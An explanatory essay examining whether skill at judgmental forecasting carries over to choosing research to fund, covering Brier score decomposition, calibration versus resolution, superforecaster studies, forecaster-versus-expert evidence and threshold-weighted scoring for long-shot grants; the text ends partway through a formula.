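# Does skill at forecasting carry over to choosing which research to fund?

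## What forecasters are scored on and what funders have to decide

Judgmental forecasting means assigning numerical probabilities to future events, such as a 70% chance that a government falls by June or a 5% chance that a drug wins approval this year. Once the outcomes are known, anyone with enough of a person's forecasts can work out how accurate that person is. Forecasting tournaments have identified a small group of people with outstanding records, whom researchers call superforecasters. Prediction markets, where traders bet on events, produce probabilities for the same sort of question.

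Research funders, like forecasters, have to predict outcomes. An agency or foundation reads proposals, judges which will succeed, and pays before anyone knows. People who are good at forecasting would plausibly be good at this too, and some organisations have started to act on this idea. *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023) described a pilot in which the Washington think tank Federation of American Scientists and the forecasting platform Metaculus asked forecasters to assess research proposals. Whether forecasting skill carries over to funding depends on what good forecasters are good at and what funders need.

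### A tournament question and its score

A tournament question has fixed wording, a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) gives an example that asks whether there will be substantial military conflict between China and North Korea during 2014. The example is in the style of the Aggregative Contingent Estimation program, a four-year contest sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Competitors gave a probability every day until the event occurred or time ran out. The organisers scored each day's forecast, averaged the daily scores for each question, and then averaged across questions, so a question open for months counted no more than one open for a week. The contest posed hundreds of questions, on subjects from elections to the spread of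 disease.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two that do not, the errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, their squares are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and the score is about 0.16. Lower scores are better. A perfect record earns 0, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so scores on that original scale run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as the ones here.

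Squaring the error removes any gain from bluffing. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% can expect a score of 0.21; one who believes 70% and says 100% can expect 0.30. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

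Under the same formula, any single score depends heavily on luck. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question, and the worse forecaster comes out ahead on 30% of the questions. It takes roughly 340 independent questions before that gap reaches twice its standard error. A big tournament can supply that many, but a programme officer who makes a few dozen grants has too few results to detect such a gap.

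### Calibration and resolution

A good Brier score can come from two different abilities, and the difference matters a lot when choosing projects. Suppose three forecasters predict the same 100 events, of which 30 happen. Ames says 30% every time. Boyd says 60% for a group of 40 events, of which 24 happen, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 happen. Cole sorts the events into the same two groups as Boyd but says 90% for the first and 40% for the second.

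| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Boyd | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Cole | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The Brier score in each row equals miscalibration, minus resolution, plus uncertainty. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation, which groups forecasts by their stated probability p. If q is now the share of events in a group that happened, the group's average score is again (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaged over groups, the first term is miscalibration, the squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened. The second term is the variation in outcomes within groups, which equals the variation in the whole set (uncertainty) minus the variation between groups (resolution).

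Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Resolution is how far the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. Ames reported only the base rate (the share of cases in the class that succeed), which gives perfect calibration and no resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that calibrated forecasts are not difficult to produce if resolution is not also required.

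Calibration is also easier to repair than resolution. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, point out that a statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution. Anyone who has seen Cole's track record can read Cole's "90%" as 60% and "40%" as 10%, which turns Cole's forecasts into Boyd's. Relabelling can't help Ames, who gave every event the same probability. Ames still has a better Brier score than Cole. Someone who had to pick 40 of the 100 events, and wanted as many as possible to happen, would get 24 using either Boyd's or Cole's forecasts. Ames's forecasts would give no reason to prefer any event, and a random 40 would contain about 12 that happen.

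The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. It is 0.21 when 30% of events happen and just under 0.05 when 5% happen. A Brier score of 0.05 would therefore be superb on the first set of questions but no better than always forecasting the base rate on the second, so it is meaningless to compare someone's raw score on elections with their raw score on long-shot research projects. Merkle and Hartman describe a further problem with tournaments that mix different kinds of questions. Splitting the score into uncertainty, calibration and resolution assumes one kind of event with one base rate, such as rain. If the questions range from wars to stock indices, "yes" on one has nothing in common with "yes" on another, and the calibration and resolution figures change with the arbitrary choice of which answer to list first.

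The last column of the table, AUC ("area under the curve", after a plot used to assess medical tests), measures only ranking. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it. For forecasts, it is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Boyd and Cole have the same AUC because they put the events in the same order. AUC is closer to a funder's needs than the Brier score, but it treats all successes as equal.

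### Prices as probabilities

In a prediction market the forecast is a price. The simplest contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the event 60% likely and sees the contract at 40 cents expects to make 20 cents by buying, and such purchases push the price up. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, explain that the price can be read as the market's probability if traders are indifferent to risk. That assumption is reasonable when stakes are small, but less so when the event itself would make traders richer or poorer.

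Their example is a 2003 contract that paid $100 if Admiral John Poindexter, a Pentagon research official, lost that post by the end of August. It traded at about 40 early on, jumped to around 80 within minutes of the first press reports of a resignation, fell back towards 50 later in August, and closed at 96 on the day he submitted a resignation letter. Such markets are now a large business. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) put a year's trading at $39.7 billion on Kalshi and $36.2 billion on Polymarket, the two dominant exchanges. Sports made up 87% of Kalshi's trading and 38% of Polymarket's. An analyst can score market prices the same way as a person's forecasts. In one variant, the decision market, prices also determine which option goes ahead.

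### The funder's problem

A funder has a fixed budget and more applicants than it can pay. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) gives the success rate for the European Research Council's Advanced Grants as around 10%. In its model, the funder sees a noisy signal of each applicant's merit and funds everyone above a threshold, set to exhaust the budget. The funder doesn't have to estimate probabilities, because it only needs to determine which applicants are above the threshold. In practice, reviewers tend to give ratings, for instance on a scale from 1 to 9, as an essay from the Good Science Project notes.

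The results of funded research arrive late and often in a form that nobody expected. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, trace the leukaemia drug Gleevec to studies that the US National Institutes of Health funded between the 1960s and the 1980s; its sales peaked in 2015. They also describe a National Science Foundation grant titled "concrete computational complexity", which paid for work on the RSA algorithm and so helped make secure internet commerce possible. A forecaster could have assigned accurate probabilities to every milestone in that application and still missed why the work mattered. Many of the agencies' other projects failed outright or brought only small gains.

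Because projects differ in value this way, a funder has to estimate what a project would be worth as well as its chance of success. Wu and Dworkin multiply the probability of each outcome by its value and add up the results. They rate value on a 1–10 scale on which each extra point means a doubling, so a project rated 10 is worth 32 times one rated 5. One proposal in their pilot was for an organisation that would test antibodies against human proteins. Metaculus' *Assuming the antibody characterization FRO is funded by 2025* asked whether the project would finish testing antibodies for 15,000 proteins before 2031. This is an ordinary tournament question, and 14 forecasters gave a joint probability of 38%. A companion question, *What will be the average impact score*, asked how highly judges would rate the achievement in 2032. The middle half of the forecast ran from 3.8 to 6.7, about a sevenfold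 range in value. The judges' ratings will themselves be opinions. Like citations and patents, they are proxy outcomes, measurable stand-ins for what a project was worth.

Funders also have to estimate how much difference their money would make. Suppose two projects are equally valuable if they succeed. One has an 80% chance of success with the grant and 75% without it, because other funders are interested. The other has a 20% chance with the grant and none without. The first is more likely to succeed, but a grant to the second does four times as much good in expectation. Wu and Dworkin call this the "but for" effect of funding. Estimating it takes two forecasts per project, one with the grant and one without, and only the forecast for the decision actually made can be checked against an outcome. Their pilot avoided the problem by assuming that the projects had no chance without the grant,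 which is plausible for $50 million proposals that neither universities nor companies would take on, but not for most applications. Similarly, nobody learns how a rejected proposal would have done unless it finds money elsewhere, so a panel that turns down a brilliant project isn't marked down for it.

| | Forecasting tournament | Research funding |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put a probability on every question | Pick a few proposals and decline the rest |
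| Wait for the answer | Often a week to several months | Years, sometimes decades |
| Outcome | An event with a definition fixed in advance | Open-ended; usually a proxy |
| Weight of each case | Equal | A few projects may hold most of the value |
| Cases with a known outcome | All | Mostly those that got money |
| Effect of the choice on the outcome | Normally none | The grant changes the odds |
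| Feedback on skill | Hundreds of scored answers | Few, late and noisy |

Slow and patchy feedback makes it hard to find out who is good at choosing projects, and hard for anyone to improve, but a skill learned elsewhere could still work well. Unequal value and the effect of the money are a more serious obstacle to applying forecasting skill to funding, because they change what the funder has to estimate. Someone could be very good at predicting whether milestones will be met without being especially good at judging which milestones matter.

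### Three claims about transfer

"Good forecasters would make good funders" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that good forecasters give better probabilities on research questions, such as whether an experiment will replicate or a trial will meet its goal. This is fairly easy to test. Researchers can take people with known forecasting records on other subjects, give them research questions that will be answered within a year or two, and compare their scores with those of specialists and with the base rate. The comparison needs to separate calibration from resolution, because a generalist who knows that most trials of a certain kind fail can score respectably without being able to tell which ones will succeed.

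A stronger claim is that good forecasters rank proposals better. The relevant evidence is predictive validity, the correlation between scores given before funding and outcomes measured afterwards, or an AUC for the same data. Both are subject to range restriction, so if outcomes exist only for funded proposals, which all had high scores, the correlation will look weaker than it is across the whole pool. The most informative cases are those where low-ranked proposals went ahead anyway. This claim does not depend on the first, since Cole, whose probabilities are badly inflated, would rank proposals as well as Boyd.

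Funders ultimately care whether good forecasters fund portfolios that do better. A ranking by chance of success could be accurate and still fill a portfolio with safe, minor projects that would have found money anyway. The direct test is to assign applications at random to forecasters or an ordinary panel, give each group part of the budget to allocate, and compare the total value produced. Azoulay and Li recommend randomised trials of this general kind for evaluating grant programmes. They also advise funders to think in terms of a portfolio, where a high failure rate among individual projects can be part of good funding. A trial comparing forecasters with a panel would take a long time, and it would need many grants because, if one project in a hundred accounts for most of the value, whichever group happened to draw it will look like the better judge.

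## Whether skilled forecasters stay skilled across subjects and tasks

Forecasting skill can only carry over to funding if it lasts. Someone could win a forecasting tournament by luck, or by knowing a lot about one region, and neither would help a funder much. Most of the evidence on this comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won IARPA's four-year contest.

### The Good Judgment Project

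The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers launched the project in 2011 as one of five academic teams in the contest. According to Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, more than 25,000 forecasters in the contest made well over a million predictions on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. The forecasters were volunteers, so they were presumably more interested in current affairs than most people.

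*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes how the project chose its superforecasters. Each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. At the end, the organisers ranked everyone, using Brier scores for people who stated probabilities and earnings for people who traded in the project's prediction markets. They put the top 2% together in elite teams for the following season.

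People picked for very high scores should expect to do less well next time, because luck usually contributes to such scores. If luck accounted for half of the variation in the first year's scores, the top 2% would on average have lost half their lead in the second. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) found that superforecasters did not show the expected decline, two years in a row. They stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics.

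That is strong evidence against luck but weaker evidence for a fixed talent, because the organisers changed the superforecasters' circumstances when they selected them. The elite teams outperformed every other group, and according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, their members were also more likely to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. The elite teams therefore differed in both who was on them and how they worked, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Mellers and colleagues concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". A funder who hires a superforecaster to read proposals alone gets the ability that person was selected for, without the benefit of working in an elite team.

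Experiments support part of the claim that skilled forecasters are "created". Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to conditions that tested training in probabilistic reasoning and work in teams. Both improved accuracy, and because assignment was random, the gains can't be due to more diligent people having signed up for the training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the contest and tests a training module meant to reduce common biases.

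### What accurate forecasters have in common

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers and colleagues also looked for traits that predict accuracy among 743 participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The more accurate participants tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open-minded thinking styles. Training, teamwork and effort also predicted accuracy, with effort measured by how long people deliberated and how often they updated their forecasts. The best forecasters saw forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice and constant attention to the news.

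Updating matters partly because the contest averaged forecasters' scores over all the days a question was open. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and on day 50 the news makes it fairly clear that the event won't happen. Two forecasters both start at 50%. One drops to 5% on day 50, and the other does so only on day 80. Their average Brier scores are about 0.13 and 0.20, where lower is better. A funder usually decides on a single day at the start, when these two would be tied. So part of a superforecaster's skill would help little in choosing grants, though it could help in deciding whether to renew them.

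Atanasov and Himmelstein collected over 40 measures that researchers have used to spot good forecasters, from more than 20 papers, and sorted them into five kinds. The table lists the five kinds roughly from the strongest predictor of accuracy to the weakest.

| Kind of measure | Examples | Needs known outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Past Brier scores | Yes |
| Intersubjective | Closeness to the consensus of other forecasters | No |
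| Behavioural | Frequency and size of updates, time spent, number of questions answered | No |
| Dispositional | Reasoning tests, thinking-style and personality questionnaires | No |
| Expertise | Knowledge tests, degrees, publications, self-rated expertise | No |

They concluded that asking people about their expertise or thinking patterns does not help to predict who will be consistently accurate. This qualifies the 2015 finding about open-mindedness, since a trait can correlate with accuracy across hundreds of people and still be too weak a signal for choosing between two candidates. Tests of reasoning and records of how people update their forecasts were better predictors than questionnaires. These results count against the usual way of choosing grant reviewers, because credentials and publications are in the weakest category of predictors. But the studies measured accuracy on tournament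 questions, most of which anyone could research from public news. Expertise may count for more when the question is whether a laboratory method will work.

The intersubjective measures did strikingly well. They work because the average of many forecasts is usually fairly accurate, so someone who is consistently close to it is probably accurate too. A funder could use them without waiting ten years for results. But they reward agreement, so if most reviewers underrate the most valuable proposals, a panel chosen this way would have too few people who recognize their value.

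### Separating skill from luck

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, distinguish performance, which is what the scores show, from skill, which is the stable ability behind them. The simplest model is

X = T + E,

where X is the observed score, T is the person's true level and E is random error. Averaging over more questions shrinks E and leaves T alone.

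Suppose that skill accounts for 2% of the variation in people's scores on a single question, and luck for the rest. If the questions are independent, skill accounts for n/(n + 49) of the variation in average scores after n questions, which is 17% after 10 questions, 67% after 100 and 87% after 340. A forecaster should keep the same share of their lead in another season of the same length. The 2% is made up, but the results fit the practice of organisers, who treat about 100 questions as the minimum for a reliable track record. That many will identify people who are much better than average, but telling two good forecasters apart can take several hundred. Even if each grant were as informative as a tournament question, skill would explain 38% of the variation in programme officers' records after 30 completed grants.

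Real tournaments are messier, because people choose which questions to answer and when. Someone who answers only easy questions will have a flattering Brier score. The usual remedy is to compare each forecaster with everyone else on the same question, by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the spread. Himmelstein and colleagues went further and used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In its standard form, the probability that someone answers a question correctly is

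1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Someone one unit better has an 88% chance if a is 2, but only 62% if a is 0.5, so the second question reveals much less about who is good. The forecasting version replaces right and wrong with an accuracy score, and allows for the fact that questions get easier as the deadline approaches.

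The data came from IARPA's follow-up contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which began in 2017 and ran for two seasons of six to eight months. IARPA assigned forecasters to the competing research groups at random, so no group could win by recruiting better people. Intelligence, measured before the contest, consistently predicted accuracy. Such psychometric tests were most useful early on, when few questions had resolved. As results came in, past accuracy became the stronger predictor. The item response method also identified skill better than the simpler scores that many earlier studies used.

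This supports the claim that forecasting skill is stable, at least from one batch of geopolitical questions to the next. It also suggests that funders should choose people by track record when they have one. Most funders never do, so they have to choose without past scores, as a tournament organiser does in the first week.

### A one-hour test

A quicker way to find good forecasters would help with that problem. A team led by Mark Himmelstein at the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, has developed *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which takes about an hour. It combines cognitive tasks with a small set of real forecasting questions. Some tasks involve extending patterns or revising a probability given new evidence. Another checks for the common error of treating 9 in 100 as more than 1 in 10 because 9 is the bigger number. The test doesn't need a large tournament running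 alongside it, because test-takers' forecasts can be scored against past forecasts on the same questions. The organisers still have to wait a month or more for the questions to resolve.

The test explains 75% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87 between test results and accuracy. If forecasters' average Brier scores typically differ from the mean by 0.04, predictions of those scores based on the test would typically be off by 0.02. The 75% figure doesn't measure how often high scorers are right or how predictable the events are.

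An earlier version explained a little over 60%, and the cognitive tasks alone explained around 40%. Much of the test's power therefore comes from the forecasting questions, and having people make forecasts is still the best way to find out whether they can forecast. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at revising probabilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. This is some of the best evidence that forecasting involves a more specific ability as well as general intelligence.

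The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters. The test may have attracted unusually able people, or the ability may be much more common than "top 2%" suggests. Only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. The earlier version of the test was better at identifying poor forecasters than the very best, so a funder could use such a test more confidently to screen out weak reviewers than to choose a chief reviewer.

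### Generalists against experts

Superforecasters became famous largely because of reports that they beat experts, including intelligence analysts with access to classified information. This matters for funding because most reviewers of research proposals are specialists in the proposal's field. If generalists with good forecasting records beat specialists at predicting wars and elections, they might also be better at predicting which projects will succeed.

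Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin looked for every study that compared top forecasters with domain experts, and found surprisingly few. In their review for the consultancy Arb, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), they were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but thought the evidence comparing them with experts was thin. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Other studies had too few experts to produce a good joint forecast, or used experts who had aims besides accuracy. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and it found the forecasters were about 3% better.

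The best-known claim is that superforecasters were 30% better than intelligence analysts. David Ignatius, who had seen leaked results from the contest, made it public in a 2013 *Washington Post* column. Later writers usually supported it with an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared forecasts on 139 questions. The Good Judgment Project's best method had an average Brier score of 0.15, and a prediction market used by intelligence analysts had 0.23, so the project's error was about 35% lower.

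The comparison tested two ways of combining forecasts as much as two groups of people. The project's method took recent forecasts from selected members, gave more weight to those with better records and test results, and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The analysts' forecasts were combined only through the price in a prediction market with little trading. When Goldstein and colleagues compared that market with the project's own prediction market, the two did about equally well. A plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse. The researchers had also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

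Leech and Yagudin's first draft attributed the winning method to superforecasters. A commenter, Tim Oliver, pointed out that the method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters, and Leech and Yagudin corrected their text. They knew of no other study that compared superforecasters with the analysts' market. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment also objected that most of the research in the review didn't include superforecasters, and argued that the best results come from combining them with experts. His objection is fair, but it applies equally to the 30% claim, which the company had promoted by citing the Goldstein paper.

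The analysts' market also probably did not test expertise. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on forecasting in government, noted in the comments that analysts specialise while the questions ranged widely. For example, a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the rouble.

Tetlock's earlier book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), is another common source for the idea that generalists match experts. Leech found that the "dilettantes" in its main experiment were experts with PhDs, forecasting outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse than both the dilettantes and the specialists. The book is therefore evidence that specializing in a region added little for people who already had advanced training, but it doesn't show that a clever outsider can do as well without that training.

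On world events, good generalist forecasters seem about as accurate as experts, and perhaps slightly more accurate when both work in crowds, even though the generalists work from public information. This is far from enough reason to replace expert reviewers, and specialists may have more of an advantage in technical subjects. Leech and Yagudin estimate a 40% chance that expertise significantly improves forecasts in complex fields such as machine learning.

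Forecasts of AI progress have since given that suspicion some support. Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote in 2026 that he was underwhelmed by superforecasters' accuracy on AI benchmarks, where they had often underestimated progress. Typical experts had made the same mistake, so a lack of expertise doesn't fully explain it. A plausible explanation is that both groups relied on past rates of change in a field that was speeding up. Superforecasters usually rely on base rates, which work well when the future resembles the past, but research funders are often looking for cases where it won't.

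### Good judgment, or one part of it

Even if forecasting skill is stable and fairly general, it might be only one part of good judgment. Linch, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about where money does the most good, started a discussion about whether the two are the same thing. Respondents argued that judgment is broader and includes setting a direction. A funder has to work out which questions are worth asking, a skill that forecasting tournaments don't test because competitors are given the questions.

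Others see less of a gap. In the comments on a later post, one person argued that every grant is an implicit forecast that the recipient will accomplish something, and that it would be better to make it explicit. A superforecaster who works at the charity adviser Founders Pledge described forecasting as "institutionalized good judgment". On this view, the benefit comes mostly from what people do to produce the probabilities, such as breaking a problem into parts and finding out exactly where they disagree. The same person doubted that any important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one.

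These comments were prompted by *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an April 2026 post by mabramov, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the play-money prediction market Manifold for about a year. The post puts effective altruist spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million and argues that it has achieved little. mabramov wrote that supporters started with a tool and went looking for problems, and that forecasting is a dangerous hobby because it's a game that feels like useful work. *Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded*, a reply posted within days, countered that platforms such as Manifold and Metaculus give tens of thousands of people free information every day, and put the largest funder's contribution at about $50 million over nearly a decade.

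The argument most relevant to choosing projects came up in the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated*. One commenter defended forecasting as a way to find talent and listed people who had gone on to other things. Joel Becker, another former number one on Manifold, ran well-known studies of how much AI tools speed up programmers. Peter Wildeford founded the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The commenter also listed mabramov, for a good record of early-stage grants. A sceptic asked whether any of these people had succeeded because of their forecasting and guessed that it was "just positive selection", meaning that able people do well at several things, including forecasting.

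A lawyer then offered a counterexample, saying that a high ranking on Metaculus had led to work at the research group Epoch AI, including a report on how fast robot production could grow. The lawyer saw no other way to have got that work. The sceptic replied that this was a forecasting record leading to a forecasting job, but the lawyer answered that most of the report was research and data collection. Mabramov accepted that forecasting had helped to identify some talent, but estimated that only 5 to 10 previously unknown people, and certainly fewer than 25, owed their roles to it. The reply post's author thought 25 was a lot.

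These examples are weak evidence because they include only successes. Nobody in the thread counted the top forecasters who did nothing notable afterwards, or the people who achieved as much without forecasting. If someone got a job through their forecasting record, that shows only that an employer believed in the record. The mention of mabramov's grants is the closest thing in the debate to direct evidence about funding, but it concerns only one person, who doesn't think forecasting is very useful.

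Selection could easily produce a pattern like this. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that accurate forecasters also tend to excel at other quantitative and logical tasks, and intelligence predicts accuracy in nearly every study. Suppose intelligence has a correlation of 0.5 with forecasting skill and 0.4 with skill at picking grants, and nothing else links the two skills. Their correlation with each other will then be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A funder could get some benefit from hiring good forecasters, even if forecasting skill doesn't itself make people better at picking grants. But an ordinary reasoning test would be a better predictor, at 0.4, and takes an hour or two instead of nine months. A forecasting record is worth the trouble only if it predicts good grant-making beyond what intelligence predicts, which is why the Forecasting Proficiency Test's finding about more specific abilities matters.

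Motivation is harder to measure but may be just as important. Tournaments give people frequent scores, a public ranking and, for the best, admiring teammates. Mellers and colleagues argue that these incentives bring out a level of performance that laboratory studies of typical behaviour would miss. By one account, members of the Good Judgment Project received a $150 gift card for a year's work, so money was not the attraction. Those who kept checking the news for nine months must have enjoyed it or badly wanted to win. Some would no doubt be just as conscientious when reviewing grant proposals, but they would have no leaderboard and might wait ten years to learn how they had done.

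## Why an accurate forecaster may or may not pick the best projects

Even if superforecasters' skill carried over fully to research questions, their forecasts might not help anyone choose projects. Tournaments identify good forecasters by their Brier scores, which depend very little on spotting rare successes.

Suppose Ames and Cole now assess 100 research proposals, of which 2 will be great successes. Ames again gives every proposal the base rate, 2%. Cole gives 40% to 12 proposals, which include both successes, and 0% to the other 88.

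Ames's squared error is 0.9604 on each success and 0.0004 on each of the 98 failures, for an average of 0.0196. Cole's is 0.36 on each success, 0.16 on each of the ten failures in the favoured group, and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.0232.

| | Ames | Cole |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0196 | 0.0232 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Great successes expected from 10 grants | 0.2 | 1.7 |

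Ames has a better Brier score than Cole. Cole is overconfident, since only 2 of the 12 proposals Cole favours (17%) succeed. Even a forecaster who gave every proposal a 0% chance would beat Cole, with a score of 0.0200. Yet a funder with ten grants to make would find about eight times as many great successes by following Cole as by following Ames. Cole's result is unlikely to be luck, because 12 proposals drawn at random would include both successes only 1.3% of the time.

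Murphy's 1993 paper on weather forecasting, *What is a good forecast?*, separates a forecast's quality (how well it matches what happens) from its value (the benefit people get from using it). How quality relates to value depends on the decisions people make with the forecast.

### The decisions behind a Brier score

Suppose a grant costs K and a success is worth V. The grant is worth making if the chance of success is above c = K/V. For example, if a success is worth 20 times the grant, the threshold c is 5%. A funder who follows this rule can still lose K by funding a project that fails, or V − K by rejecting one that would have succeeded. As fractions of V, these losses are c and 1 − c.

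Now take a forecast p and average the loss over every threshold from 0 to 1. If the project would succeed (outcome 1), funders with thresholds above p wrongly turn it down, and the average loss is

∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2.

If the project would fail (outcome 0), funders with thresholds below p waste their money, and the average loss is

∫ from 0 to p of c dc = p²/2.

Both results are half the squared error, so the Brier score is exactly twice the decision loss averaged evenly over all thresholds. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, credit the general version of this result to a 1989 paper by Mark Schervish.

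The even averaging hurts Cole. Baranovski (2026) points out in *One Curve, Different Weights* that a threshold of 90% counts as much as one of 5%, even for someone who only uses one of them. Half the weight in a Brier score falls on thresholds above 50%, where a success is worth less than twice the grant. Someone who funds long shots hopes for successes worth 20 or 100 times the grant, so the relevant thresholds are 5% and 1%.

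If grants cost $1 million and a great success is worth $20 million, a funder who trusts Ames makes no grants, because Ames's 2% forecast is below the 5% threshold for breaking even. A funder who trusts Cole spends $12 million and gets $40 million of value. Cole's overconfidence does harm only when a success is worth between 2.5 and 6 times the grant. If a success is worth four times the grant, for example, the funder spends $12 million on projects worth $8 million. Above six times, Cole is the better guide. Medical statisticians sometimes plot the loss at each threshold to see which decisions poor calibration harms most. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) calls this plot a Brier curve.

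The value of real forecasts also depends on the user. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts compared its high-resolution forecast with its ensemble, which combines many runs of a weather model. It calculated the value of each to users with different cost-loss ratios. This ratio is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it prevents, and it equals the threshold c. For users with very low or very high ratios, the high-resolution forecast was no more valuable than historical climate averages. The ensemble was useful to a much wider range of users.

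### Better scores for long shots

One remedy is to average the loss only over thresholds that a funder might use. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of the Brier score that does this, and Zhu, Zheng and Chan let the user weight each threshold separately. Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 10%, Ames's loss is 3.4 times Cole's.

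Another option is logarithmic scoring, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Flores and colleagues show that this weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so thresholds near 0 and 1 count for much more than those in the middle. Cole scores better, with an average penalty of 0.069 compared with 0.098 for Ames. But if either success had been among the 88 proposals Cole put at 0%, Cole's penalty would have been infinite.

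Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues for this kind of scoring with a simple example. If an event has a true chance of 10%, a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score on average than one of 25%, although Jewson considers the 0% forecast "a disaster". The 0% forecast misleads people whose threshold for acting is below 10%, while the 25% forecast misleads people with thresholds between 10% and 25%, which is a wider range. A funder of long shots has a threshold below 10%, so the 0% forecast is the one that would mislead them.

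A forecaster can also have an excellent tournament average with no skill at rare events, because the average mixes them with common ones. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that Brier scores put too much emphasis on questions with high base rates. On events with a 5% base rate, perfect foresight improves a forecaster's score by less than 0.05. On coin-flip questions, a forecaster can gain more than that just by sorting the events into a group that happens 73% of the time and a group that happens 27% of the time.

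AUC has a similar flaw. Baranovski shows that it gives equal weight to a ranking's performance at every cutoff, so performance when funding the top 80% of proposals counts as much as when funding the top 10%. Suppose Dunn places the great successes at random in the top half of the ranking, while Ellis places half of them at the very top and the rest at random throughout. Both have an AUC of about 0.75. A funder who can pay for 10% of proposals would fund 20% of the great successes using Dunn's ranking and 55% using Ellis's.

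*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains why evaluating forecasts only on the extreme events that occurred is misleading. If a funder judged reviewers only on the two great successes here, Cole's 40% would look better than Ames's 2%, but an enthusiast who gave 90% to all 100 proposals would look best. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. The funder would then find 2 successes among Cole's 12 favourites and the same 2 among the enthusiast's 100.

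### How much ranking ability is worth

Most projects are neither great successes nor worthless, so a more realistic model lets value vary continuously. Assume that the logarithm of a project's value has a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that reviewers' scores are also normal and have a correlation of r with it. If a funder pays for the top 10% of proposals by score, the average value of the funded projects, divided by the average for all proposals, is

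Φ(s·r − 1.28) / 0.10.

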